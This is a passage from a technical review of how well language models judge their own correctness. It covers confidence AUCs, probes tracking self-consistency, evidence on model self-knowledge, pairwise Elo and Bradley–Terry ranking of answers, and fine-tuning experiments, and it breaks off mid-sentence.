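$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

*I* is the information that confidence gives about correctness, and *H* is the total uncertainty about correctness. Four small models answered 5,000 trivia questions, and their token probabilities provided the measure of confidence.

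| Model | Accuracy | Share of uncertainty removed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 48% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58% | 26% | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56% | 21% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 63% | 15% | 0.76 |

Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy by 26 percentage points, to 74%, and Gemma-2's by 17, to 80%. Gemma-2 was still more accurate because it had started well ahead. Here AUC and the share of uncertainty removed put the models in the same order, so correcting for accuracy did not change their ranking.

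An earlier version of the work ranked Mistral first, but the program that graded the answers often missed correct ones inside longer sentences, and some models were wordier than others. Fixing the program moved Mistral to third. It still makes mistakes, so close rankings may change again.

Cacioli's atlas covers many more models, though it doesn't adjust its AUCs for accuracy. It uses stated scores from 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions. The AUCs ran from 0.50 (chance) for Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.77 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.65.

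Cacioli examined why newer models improved on their predecessors, using questions that the older model had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. AUC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B mainly because the newer model answered 83% of those questions correctly. It remained very confident about its new errors. AUC also rose from 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.5, but here the newer model was less confident about the errors it still made, by 8 points on average. DeepSeek V3.2 was also less confident than V3.1 about the errors it still made, but by only 2 points.

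The few results for the newest models cover narrow tasks. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.90 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions, based on the probability the model gave its chosen option. Of the 979 answers with a probability of at least 0.9, 26 were wrong. For a competitor, Solar Decide, 110 of 1,017 were wrong.

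Stated scores did much worse in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested whether models could tell a teenager's writing from other people's. Claude Fable 5's confidence correlated only 0.12 with being right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when wrong than when right. The task is unusual, and models may estimate their own ability at it poorly. Neither study adjusts for accuracy, and the tasks are too different to show whether option probabilities are generally better than stated scores.

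### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Training can greatly improve a model's confidence scores, but what the model learns matters. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten fairly small models whose weights anyone can download, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, and Microsoft's phi-4.

The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. Before training, they asked each model to predict its accuracy on questions it had not yet answered. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.04.

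They then attached a probe to a copy of each model and trained the probe and a small set of adjustable weights inside the copy to predict the original model's accuracy. On new topics, the correlation rose to 0.73. The first figure comes from stated numbers and the second from a probe, so some of the improvement may come from reading the model's internal activity instead of its words.

To find out what the probes had learned, Yax and colleagues compared their predictions with the models' self-consistency. They calculated it directly from the option probabilities:

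$$\text{self-consistency}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

*M* is the number of options and *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. The result is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives all the probability to one option.

Self-consistency usually goes with accuracy in a model that knows the subject, but the two can come apart completely:

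| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the three wrong options | Accuracy | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

On science and medicine, the probes' predictions followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy. With Qwen3.5-9B, training on some medical topics and testing on others gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.94 with self-consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the predictions followed accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for self-consistency.

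The likely reason is that the arithmetic test resembled the training questions much more closely. A model trained on other medical specialities might be tested on ophthalmology, whereas the new arithmetic problems fell between the training problems in difficulty. The arithmetic-trained models' predictions also followed self-consistency when the models were tested on science and medicine. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions tended to be closer to self-consistency when the question was further from the training material.

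Yax and colleagues compare the two patterns to knowing yourself from the inside and from the outside. A model always has access to how strongly it favours one answer, which would explain why the models learned to use self-consistency early in training and could apply it to any subject. To do better than self-consistency, a model has to learn how often it has been right on particular kinds of question, which an outside observer could also learn. The models learned this later in training, and it helped only with similar questions.

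Because the probe sat at the end of the network, it might have been reading only the answer probabilities the model was about to produce. To check this, the researchers also placed probes halfway through the network. These still tracked self-consistency but mostly failed to track accuracy, which suggests that information about how consistently the model would give an answer is present well before the output.

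### Answers that are consistently wrong

A score that follows self-consistency can't be used to distinguish the first row of the table from the last. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B's probe gave high scores to many questions on which the model almost always chose the same wrong option. The probe never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level expected from guessing, although the model's actual accuracy was often close to zero.

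It is most important for a confidence score to catch these errors, because the usual remedies don't work on them. Asking the model again produces the same answer, and withholding low-scoring answers doesn't remove the errors. Changing the cut-off can't help either, since the wrong answers have the same scores as many right ones.

The problem may have no complete solution within a single model. If the training data contain a false claim as often as a true one, the model may assign both the same confidence and contain nothing that marks which is false. People have a similar limitation with visual illusions. Caziot and Mamassian found in 2021 that people's confidence in perceptual decisions followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

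Even so, self-consistency is useful. In experiments by Yax and colleagues, it was the part of the trained score that still worked on unfamiliar subjects. But it can't be the only check where a systematic mistake would have serious consequences.

### Knowing the question or knowing yourself

A model could also produce good confidence scores without knowing anything about itself. If it can recognise hard questions, it can give them lower scores regardless of which model is answering.

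Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 20. On each of the remaining 20, only one model is right, and each model is right on 10 of them. Both models give high scores to their answers on the 60 questions they both get right, low scores on the 20 they both get wrong, and middling scores on the rest. Each model then has an AUC of 0.98, but we can't use their scores to tell which model is right on the 20 questions where only one is.

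Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for this pattern in 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before a model attempted a question, they asked it a yes-or-no question about whether it could succeed, for example whether it could solve the problem without a background paragraph they had withheld.

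The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard. In one set of general knowledge questions, a single scale of difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' underlying confidence. The models differed mainly in their cut-off for answering yes. When two models disagreed, the yes nearly always came from the one that answered yes more often overall.

The shared scale was also a poor guide to difficulty on the questions where models differed. Its correlation with the scale of actual difficulty was 0.59 on the general knowledge questions, but fell to 0.23 after excluding those on which nearly all the models had the same result or made the same prediction about whether they would succeed.

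Moran and Whiting then asked whether the more confident of two models on a question was also more likely to be right. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. Tau was 0.04 on general knowledge and 0.07 on one of the mathematics benchmarks. Among models of similar overall accuracy, the relationship remained only on that mathematics benchmark.

The exception arose because many newer models write out their reasoning before they reply, and when asked whether they could solve a problem, they often just solved it. The relationship appeared only when a model that reasons this way was paired with one that doesn't. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because the model is reporting on an attempt. The distinction may not matter to a user who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

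One study compared each model's confidence in its own ability to answer a question with the average confidence of all the models. It asked Claude 3 Haiku 20 times whether it could answer each general knowledge question, and used the share of yeses as its confidence. This predicted Haiku's results with an AUC of 0.62, while the average of one reply from each model predicted them with an AUC of 0.75. The average did better in six of the seven comparisons, and the exception, GPT-4o on broad exam questions, was almost a tie.

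*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion by training models to predict which answers were right. In its tests, Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did. A stronger model can do this by knowing the right answer, so the researchers also had each model predict from the question alone. They again concluded that the models had little special knowledge of themselves.

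### The case for some self-knowledge

Moran and Whiting's method could miss some self-knowledge because it records only a yes or no. A model could have a useful private signal that is rarely strong enough to change its judgement from one to the other. Moran and Whiting also found signs of unused information. On legal questions, Gemini Flash's own yes-or-no judgements had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. A simple classifier that used the question and counts of features in the model's written reasoning, such as "maybe" and "wait", reached 0.79.

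A model may also have little to know about itself that isn't true of other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) estimates that only about 4% of the reliable variation in a model's results on capability tests is specific to that model. The average of other models' results accounts for the rest. The estimate depends on which models are compared, but if it is roughly right, even a model with perfect self-knowledge would mostly appear to be judging how hard the question was.

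Tests of something other than correctness have had more positive results. As Moran and Whiting acknowledge, Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than outside observers. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) also describes experiments by Ackerman in which models played games that rewarded them for acting on what they knew, without requiring them to report it. The models could sometimes anticipate their own answers. But Liu and colleagues say there is mixed evidence on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge, and note that Binder's models struggled with harder and less familiar tasks.

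The difference between knowing what you will answer and knowing whether it is right may reconcile some of these findings. Yax and colleagues' probes predicted well how consistently a model would give the same answer, even on subjects far from the probes' training data. This could reflect self-knowledge, but the researchers didn't test whether a probe on a different model could predict the first model's consistency equally well from the question alone. If it could, self-consistency too might mostly reflect which questions are hard for every model.

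## How language models rank their answers by comparing pairs

Ranking hundreds of answers from a language model takes many comparative judgements and a way to combine them. Shrivastava and colleagues combine the judgements using rating systems designed for chess and other competitive games.

After a model has answered every question in a test, researchers pair each question with others chosen at random. For each pair, they show the model its answers and ask which question it is more confident about. They treat each question as a player that wins a match when the model picks it. If they draw 15 opponents for each question, each one plays about 30 matches, because they also draw it as an opponent for other questions.

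### From choices to scores

Shrivastava and colleagues tried three ways of turning the matches into scores. In the **Elo** system, every question starts with a score of 1,000. Before each match, the system predicts the chance that question *i* will beat question *j*:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_j-s_i)/K}}$$

Here *s* is a question's current score and *K* is a constant, usually 400 in these experiments. The winner gains *K* times the chance it had of losing, and the loser drops by the same amount. Two new questions each have a 50% chance, so the first match moves them to 1,200 and 800. If they meet again, the leader has a 91% chance of winning. It gains only 36 points if it does and drops 364 if it doesn't. (The equation in the paper's text has the two scores the wrong way round, which would give the leader a 9% chance. The paper's step-by-step algorithm is correct.)

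*Joint Consistency* (2026) notes that Elo scores depend on the order of the matches. After the two questions have won one match each, the winner of the second match has 1,164 points and the other has 836. **TrueSkill** extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each score is, so scores change less as matches accumulate.

The **Bradley–Terry** model avoids the problem of order by fitting all the matches at once. It gives each question a strength *s* and assumes that

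$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

Suppose answer A beats B in three of four comparisons, and B beats C in three of four. A is then three times as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C, so A is nine times as strong as C. A should therefore beat C in 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of comparisons, even if the model has never compared them. Thurstone's law, which uses bell curves, gives almost the same figure, 91%.

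Shrivastava and colleagues then rescale the scores so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0. The strengths 9, 3 and 1 become 1, 0.25 and 0. A rescaled score shows where an answer falls between the weakest and strongest in the set, not how likely it is to be right. C gets 0 even if all three answers are right. If we drop C, B falls from 0.25 to 0, although the model is no less sure of B. To turn strengths into probabilities, someone would have to check how often answers of each strength were right.

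*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) applies the method to six models and programming questions in 37 languages. It measures overconfidence by averaging the rescaled scores and subtracting accuracy. The rescaled scores for A, B and C average 42%, so a model that got all three right would be underconfident by 58 percentage points, and one that got all three wrong would be overconfident by 42. With Elo, the winner's gain always equals the loser's loss, so the average score stays at 1,000 however many answers are right. This makes weak models look overconfident and strong ones underconfident almost automatically. The paper reports that pattern, but the models' ordinary confidence ratings show only the overconfidence of weak models.

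### Comparing against scoring

Shrivastava and colleagues evaluated five models on 14 multiple-choice tests, covering subjects such as medicine, law, chemistry and common sense. They compared the pairwise method with direct scoring and repeated scoring. In direct scoring, the model gives one answer and a confidence from 0 to 1. In repeated scoring, the model answers and rates itself 15 times, and a formula combines the results. The researchers call repeated scoring self-consistency, although it uses the stated scores as well as how often the answers agree.

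| Model | Selective accuracy area: direct | Repeated | Pairs | AUC: direct | Repeated | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7% | 81.1% | 81.9% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 85.4% | 87.2% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.4% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

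The pairwise method beat direct scoring by an average of 3.5 points on selective accuracy area, and repeated scoring by 1.7. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which repeated scoring did very slightly better. These figures use whichever rating system worked best for each model, which slightly overstates the pairwise method's advantage, but using TrueSkill throughout would lower each model's result by at most 0.1 points.

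The advantage of comparing pairs over repeated scoring is less certain. Without Llama, it shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.9. On AUC, repeated scoring did better for three of the five models. Selective accuracy area and AUC can disagree because selective accuracy area also depends on how many answers are right, and repeated scoring sometimes changes the answer.

Direct scoring is clearly worse on both measures, but it takes one prompt per question, while the pairwise method takes 15 comparisons in addition to the prompt that produced the answer. Combining many comparisons averages out noise that remains in a single rating. Direct scores also bunch near the top of the scale, which creates ties.

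A single confidence signal could therefore explain even Llama's results, which show the largest gap. In the one-signal model, if the average signals for right and wrong answers are 1.5 standard deviations apart, noiseless comparisons pick the right answer 86% of the time, but ratings of "sure" or "unsure" with a badly placed cut-off have an AUC of only 0.58. Llama's figures were 0.86 and 0.58. The match is partly luck, since Llama could use more than two ratings, but it shows that a large gap doesn't require a separate ability to compare.

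The benefit also varied by subject. For Llama, comparisons raised the selective accuracy area on college chemistry from 59% to 75%, but repeated scoring worked better on all three common-sense tests. Asking GPT-4o to explain its choices didn't help. Its average fell from 87.2% to 86.8%, and it sometimes invented evidence that made it confident in both answers.

### Evidence from newer models and similar tasks

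All five of these models are now old, and few studies have directly replicated the results. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), for example, describes the pairwise method but doesn't test it. The newer evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from models comparing something other than their confidence in two answers.

In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked six models how hard medical licensing questions would be for human candidates. The models either rated one question from 0 to 100 or picked the harder of two. Across the six models and two exams, the pairwise scores agreed better with real candidates' results than the ratings did in 11 of 12 comparisons. For the best model, Gemma 4 31B, using pairwise scores instead of ratings raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.42 on one exam and from 0.41 to 0.44 on the other.

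The pairwise scores took about 40 prompts per question, while a rating took one. A single rating from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, had correlations of 0.44 and 0.49, about as good as the best combination of signals from the open models. Someone who can use a stronger model may therefore get more from one rating than from dozens of comparisons by a weaker model. Xiong and colleagues didn't ask Opus 5 to compare pairs, which might have improved its results too.

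Comparisons were less successful in *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025). GPT-4o compared how probable different statements were, given short passages of text, but the resulting scores were no better than those from asking for a probability directly. The paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of comparing unrelated passages, which could also affect comparisons of a model's confidence about unrelated questions.

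*Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) estimated how hard a question was from how plausible a model rated its wrong answers. The model scored the wrong answers one at a time, in pairs or as a whole list. The list gave the best estimates on all four sets of questions, and pairs beat single scores on only one. A model that scores a whole list can compare the answers and still use a numerical scale, so it may get some benefits of both methods. In this experiment the model also wrote the list while scoring it, which may have improved the estimates.

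Models can also compare several of their own attempts at one question. In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026), Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, write five solutions to each problem and repeatedly compare them two at a time. If the resulting ranking kept changing, the researchers treated the answer as less reliable. Adding this measure to self-consistency raised Sonnet's AUC on a set of mathematics problems from 0.82 to 0.84.

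This is a small gain on an important kind of error. Chaudhury and colleagues counted a question as unreliable if any of the five solutions was wrong. Self-consistency already catches the cases where solutions disagree, so the improvement should come from questions where all five agreed. But on HotpotQA, which mostly tests finding facts, adding the measure to self-consistency lowered Sonnet's area under the selective accuracy curve from 84% to 74%.

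### What hiding the answers changed

Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether a model needs its own answers to make these comparisons. They showed GPT-4o pairs of questions without its answers and asked, "Which question is more difficult?" The average area under the selective accuracy curve fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, only about two points below direct scoring, in which the model had its answers.

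GPT-4o could therefore rank its answers moderately well just by judging the questions, as we would expect if models largely agree about which questions are hard. But the 81.9% overstates how well it did, because even a random ranking has a selective accuracy area equal to the model's overall accuracy, which is high on many of these tests.

The five-point drop is also hard to interpret because the experiment both hid the answers and replaced a question about the model's confidence with one about difficulty in general. A model might rate a question as easy for most people and still have low confidence in its own answer.

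Any model that sees an answer can check it, not just the model that wrote it. So even if the whole drop came from hiding the answers, it wouldn't show that GPT-4o has special knowledge of itself. A better test would be to give a second model the same questions and answers and see whether it ranks them equally well. *Generalized Correctness Models* reported this kind of result for judgements of single answers.

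*Strangers to Themselves* describes a related test in which models predicted how they would respond to particular prompts. The test covered behaviours such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. The leading models' predictions were no worse when the question didn't refer to the models themselves, and the predictions matched the behaviour of smaller models about as well as that of the models that made them. If comparisons of confidence work in the same way, they mostly measure how hard a question is for language models in general.

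### The order of the two questions

Models often change their choice when the same two items appear in the opposite order. In *FiRE* (2026), which tested models as judges of translations into Chinese, more than 30% of judgements changed. In the study of medical questions, the figure ranged from 14% to 31%, depending on the model and the exam.

*DIAL* (2026) handles this by adding a term for order to the Bradley–Terry model. If *i* appears first,

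$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j+b)}}$$

where *θ* is the logarithm of a question's strength and *b* is the model's lean towards whichever item comes first. Suppose the lean is strong enough that the model picks the first of two equally strong answers 75% of the time. Answer A, which is three times as strong as B, then wins 90% of the time when it comes first and only 50% when it comes second. *Who can we trust?* (2026) points out that probabilities like these are inconsistent. A's chance of winning when A is first and B's chance of winning when B is first should add up to 1, but here they add up to 1.4.

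A simpler remedy is to ask about every pair in both orders. Xiong and colleagues did this, and gave each item half a win when the model's two choices disagreed. This doubles the number of prompts for each pair but requires no assumption about how strongly the model favors one position.

The order in which two answers are presented often affects individual choices more than the final ranking. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model compared political statements, and about 9% of its choices changed when the order was reversed. Only 1.4% changed when the request was repeated unchanged, so most of the 9% was due to order rather than randomness. The scores from the two orders still had a correlation of 0.98, because each statement appeared in many pairs.

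Shrivastava and colleagues don't report asking about pairs in both orders. Because they paired questions at random, a bias towards the first or second position would probably have made their rankings noisier without systematically favouring particular questions. Correcting for it might have improved their results.

A model's choices can be consistent in both orders and still be inaccurate. On one of the medical exams, Gemma 3 27B made the same choice in both orders 82% of the time but picked the harder question only 53% of the time.

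### Circular choices

A model may pick A over B, B over C and then C over A. No ranking fits all three choices, but a single noisy signal will produce some circles by chance. With strengths of 9:3:1, a model that compares each pair once will choose in a circle about 11% of the time:

$$(0.75\times0.75\times0.1)+(0.25\times0.25\times0.9)\approx0.11$$

If it chose at random, the figure would be 25%.

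Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured these circles with a statistic that Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith devised for human judges, the **coefficient of consistency**:

$$\zeta=1-\frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

*T* is the number of circular triples and *T*<sub>max</sub> is the largest number possible. For a large set of items, the coefficient is close to 1 − 4*r*, where *r* is the share of triples that are circular. If 11% are circular, it is about 0.55.

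Pokharel and colleagues had three small models decide which of two people more urgently needed housing or emergency care. The share of circular triples stayed about the same as they included more people, whereas it fell steadily in their simulations of a Bradley–Terry model. The researchers drew random subsets of people from one set of comparisons, so the expected share was the same for every size of subset. In the simulations, adding items made the scale longer, so more of the comparisons were easy. The difference between the two results is therefore not evidence against a single scale of urgency.

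Their results show that a model with fewer circles doesn't always give a more repeatable ranking. The Llama model had the fewest circles on all four datasets. The Qwen model had the most on three of them, but its rankings changed least on all four when the researchers repeated the process with a different sample of pairs.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) test the idea of a single scale more strictly. They asked seven models about each pair many times, using four wordings and both orders. If each item has one underlying score and each reading adds independent noise of the same kind, then when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's rate of beating C should be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. The Bradley–Terry example satisfies this rule, since A beats B and B beats C each 75% of the time,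 and A beats C 90% of the time.

The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain in nearly all the tests, including factual comparisons of US city populations and isotope half-lives. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues looked at each wording and order separately.

They suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. For example, a model might use the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B a third of the time each. It would then pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. On the factual questions, they estimated that DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of three or four rankings. But one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B, so the violations may matter little for some models.

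Chawla and colleagues didn't ask about confidence. If confidence choices broke the rule in the same way, the simplest one-signal model would be wrong, but a single signal could still explain the choices if some comparisons were noisier than others. Suppose the average signals for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. With the usual noise, A beats B 76% of the time, and B beats C equally often. If A and C come from different subjects and are much harder to compare, A might beat C only 69% of the time, which breaks the rule.

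However, independent noise can't make C beat A more than half the time. A circle that persisted over many repetitions, in both orders, would be much better evidence against a single signal than an occasional circle or a broken rule.

### How many comparisons it takes

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when there are many answers. A set of 1,000 answers has 499,500 pairs. Mozafari and colleagues estimated that pairwise scoring would take about 3.2 million prompts for their full set of 8,000 questions, while scoring a list would take one prompt per question. They compared the methods on a smaller sample instead.

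A small share of the pairs is usually enough. Xiong and colleagues repeated their analysis with fewer comparisons per question, and the table shows the correlation with real difficulty for their best and worst models.

| Comparisons per question | Gemma 4 31B, doctors' exam | Gemma 3 27B, physician assistants' exam |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

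Most of the models reached about 95% of their final performance with 10 to 15 comparisons per question. More comparisons didn't help Gemma 3, because averaging removes noise from the choices but can't add information the model lacks.

Shrivastava and colleagues found a similar levelling-off for one of the two models they checked. With GPT-4o, the lead of pairwise comparison over repeated scoring rose from 0.9 to 1.8 points when they went from 5 to 10 prompts per question, and it stayed at 1.8 with 15 prompts. With Llama, the lead kept growing, from 2.2 to 3.2 and then 4.9 points.

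These figures apply when someone has a batch of answers to rank. A user with one new answer would need a stored set of earlier questions and answers to compare it with, and about ten extra prompts each time. Steyvers and colleagues trained a model to make better choices instead of asking it to make more.

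## Whether training one judgement improves the other

If ratings and comparisons depend on one confidence signal, training that improves the signal should improve both. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, first posted in October 2025 and later revised. They trained language models to rate their answers, to compare them, or to do both. On average, models trained on only one of these judgements got no better at the other. The researchers concluded that models learn the two judgements as "distinct metacognitive routines" rather than as two expressions of one signal.

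The averages support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. Training one judgement usually did little to improve the other, but this could happen for several reasons even if both judgements use the same signal.

### How the training worked

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta has released for anyone to download. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples.

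To set the model's target confidence, the researchers asked it each question ten times and measured its self-consistency, or how often it gave the same answer. They then checked how often answers with each self-consistency score were right. For example, in a set of difficult exam questions, answers that the model gave eight times out of ten might be right only 35% of the time. The target confidence for those answers would then be 0.35, plus or minus a random amount of up to 0.05.

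A rating example paired a question with the model's most common answer and this target confidence. A comparison example showed two questions, and the correct response was the question with the higher self-consistency. Accuracy tends to rise with self-consistency, so both kinds of training taught nearly the same ordering of the questions. This makes it more surprising that training one judgement didn't improve the other.

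The training questions came from college-level exams (MMLU-PRO), school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA). Training on ratings used 800 trivia questions and 2,000 questions from each of the other two sets, while training on comparisons used 2,000 pairs from each set. The researchers tested the models on new questions from the same sets and on three subjects not used in training: common misconceptions, medicine and law. They also removed many questions that a model answered the same way every time, which made the tests harder. GPT's most common answer was right on 46% of the original mathematics questions but only 23% of those in the test.

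Two further experiments with GPT show which parts of the rating targets mattered. When the researchers used raw self-consistency as the target, without converting it to accuracy, the AUC of the ratings hardly changed, but the expected calibration error was 0.27 higher. The conversion therefore changed the scale of the ratings without helping the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers left out the random amounts, the model gave only 12 different ratings on the trivia test, compared with 81 with them. The AUC was about the same either way, as we would expect if a few well-placed ratings preserve most of the information in the signal.

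### Two ways to score a choice

Steyvers and colleagues scored comparisons in two ways. **AUCc** is how often the model chooses the question with the higher self-consistency. **AUCa** is how often it chooses the question it answers correctly, counting only pairs in which it gets one right and one wrong. Both are 0.5 for a model that chooses at random.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to one question nine times out of ten, and the right answer to another six times out of ten. Choosing the first question counts as a success under AUCc but a failure under AUCa. AUCa is more useful for finding errors, but AUCc more directly measures what the comparison training taught.

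### Gains in the trained judgement

The table shows GPT's scores on all three sets of questions before and after training. The two columns on ratings are for the model trained to rate, and the other two are for the model trained to compare.

| Test questions | AUC of ratings | Calibration error of ratings | AUCc | AUCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.57 → 0.72 | 0.55 → 0.65 |
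| Mathematics | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| Trivia | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.68 → 0.73 | 0.78 → 0.79 |
| Misconceptions (new) | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.59 → 0.68 | 0.47 → 0.56 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.75 | 0.66 → 0.80 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.70 → 0.66 |

Training GPT to rate its confidence in an answer clearly worked. Before training, it gave most answers a confidence of 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95, although it got most of the exam and mathematics questions wrong. On the new subjects, training raised AUC by 0.05 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.07. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the higher AUC didn't come from better answers. Calibration improved less reliably, and got worse on questions about misconceptions. The first version of the paper reported larger improvements, including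 a fall in calibration error from 0.42 to 0.14 on medicine.

Comparison training also worked, though the gain was clearer in AUCc than in AUCa. On the new subjects, AUCc rose by 0.07 and AUCa by 0.05. In mathematics, GPT's choices followed self-consistency much more closely after training, but it was no better at picking the question it answered correctly.

### What carried over

On the three new subjects, comparison training changed the AUC of GPT's ratings by −0.02 (interval −0.04 to 0.01) and their calibration error by 0.00. There was no reason to expect better calibration, because the comparison examples contained no confidence numbers, but a better signal could have improved AUC. Rating training changed AUCc by −0.02 (interval −0.04 to −0.01) and AUCa by 0.00.

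Results on individual subjects are less uniform. This table shows how much each score changed after training on the *other* judgement.

| Test questions | GPT: AUC of ratings | GPT: AUCc | GPT: AUCa | Llama: AUC of ratings | Llama: AUCc | Llama: AUCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | +0.08 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
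| Trivia | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Misconceptions (new) | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Medicine (new) | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Law (new) | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.04 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

The main exception is GPT's ratings on the exam questions. Comparison training raised their AUC from 0.52 to 0.60, about half the gain from training on ratings. Across all three subjects in the training data, comparison training produced about a quarter of the gain from training on ratings. The paper's summary omits these results because it covers only the new subjects. Llama's ratings showed no such pattern, so this is at most a sign of partial transfer in one model.

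GPT's comparisons on medicine are another apparent exception. After rating training, AUCa rose from 0.66 to 0.74, but AUCc stayed at 0.67. On its own, the rise is probably too large to be sampling error, but it is the largest of twelve changes in AUCa, and Llama's score on the same questions didn't change.

GPT's three changes in AUCa on new subjects average +0.03, but the paper's summary gives 0.00. The difference may come from how pairs before and after training are matched in the summary. If the model answers a question differently after training, a pair that used to contain one right answer may contain two or none.

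AUCa is a noisy measure for the same reason. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, only 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. A test of 1,000 pairs then has about 320 informative ones, and chance alone can move the score by five or six percentage points either way. This noise could hide a small transfer on one subject, but it can't explain why Llama's AUCc, which uses every pair, changed by no more than 0.01 on any subject.

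The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs. Steyvers and colleagues calculated them by resampling the test questions, which shows only how the results might differ with other questions. Training again on the same examples could produce a somewhat different model, and differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily fall within that variation.

### Training may have changed only the readout

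Rating training may have improved only the step that turns the signal into a number, and GPT's results in mathematics fit this explanation. Before any training, GPT picked the right answer in 75% of the informative pairs, but its ratings had an AUC of only 0.53. Rating training raised the AUC to 0.77, close to the 75% accuracy GPT already had when comparing answers.

Comparison training had the opposite problem, because ratings bunched near the top of the scale could have hidden an improvement in GPT's signal. After the training, GPT's calibration error was still 0.60 on exams and 0.74 on mathematics, so it must still have been giving very high ratings to answers that were mostly wrong.

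Research on what happens inside models makes this more plausible. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state a confidence *p* after its answer. The model received a reward of 2*p* − *p*² if the answer was right and −*p*² if it was wrong. If the chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is

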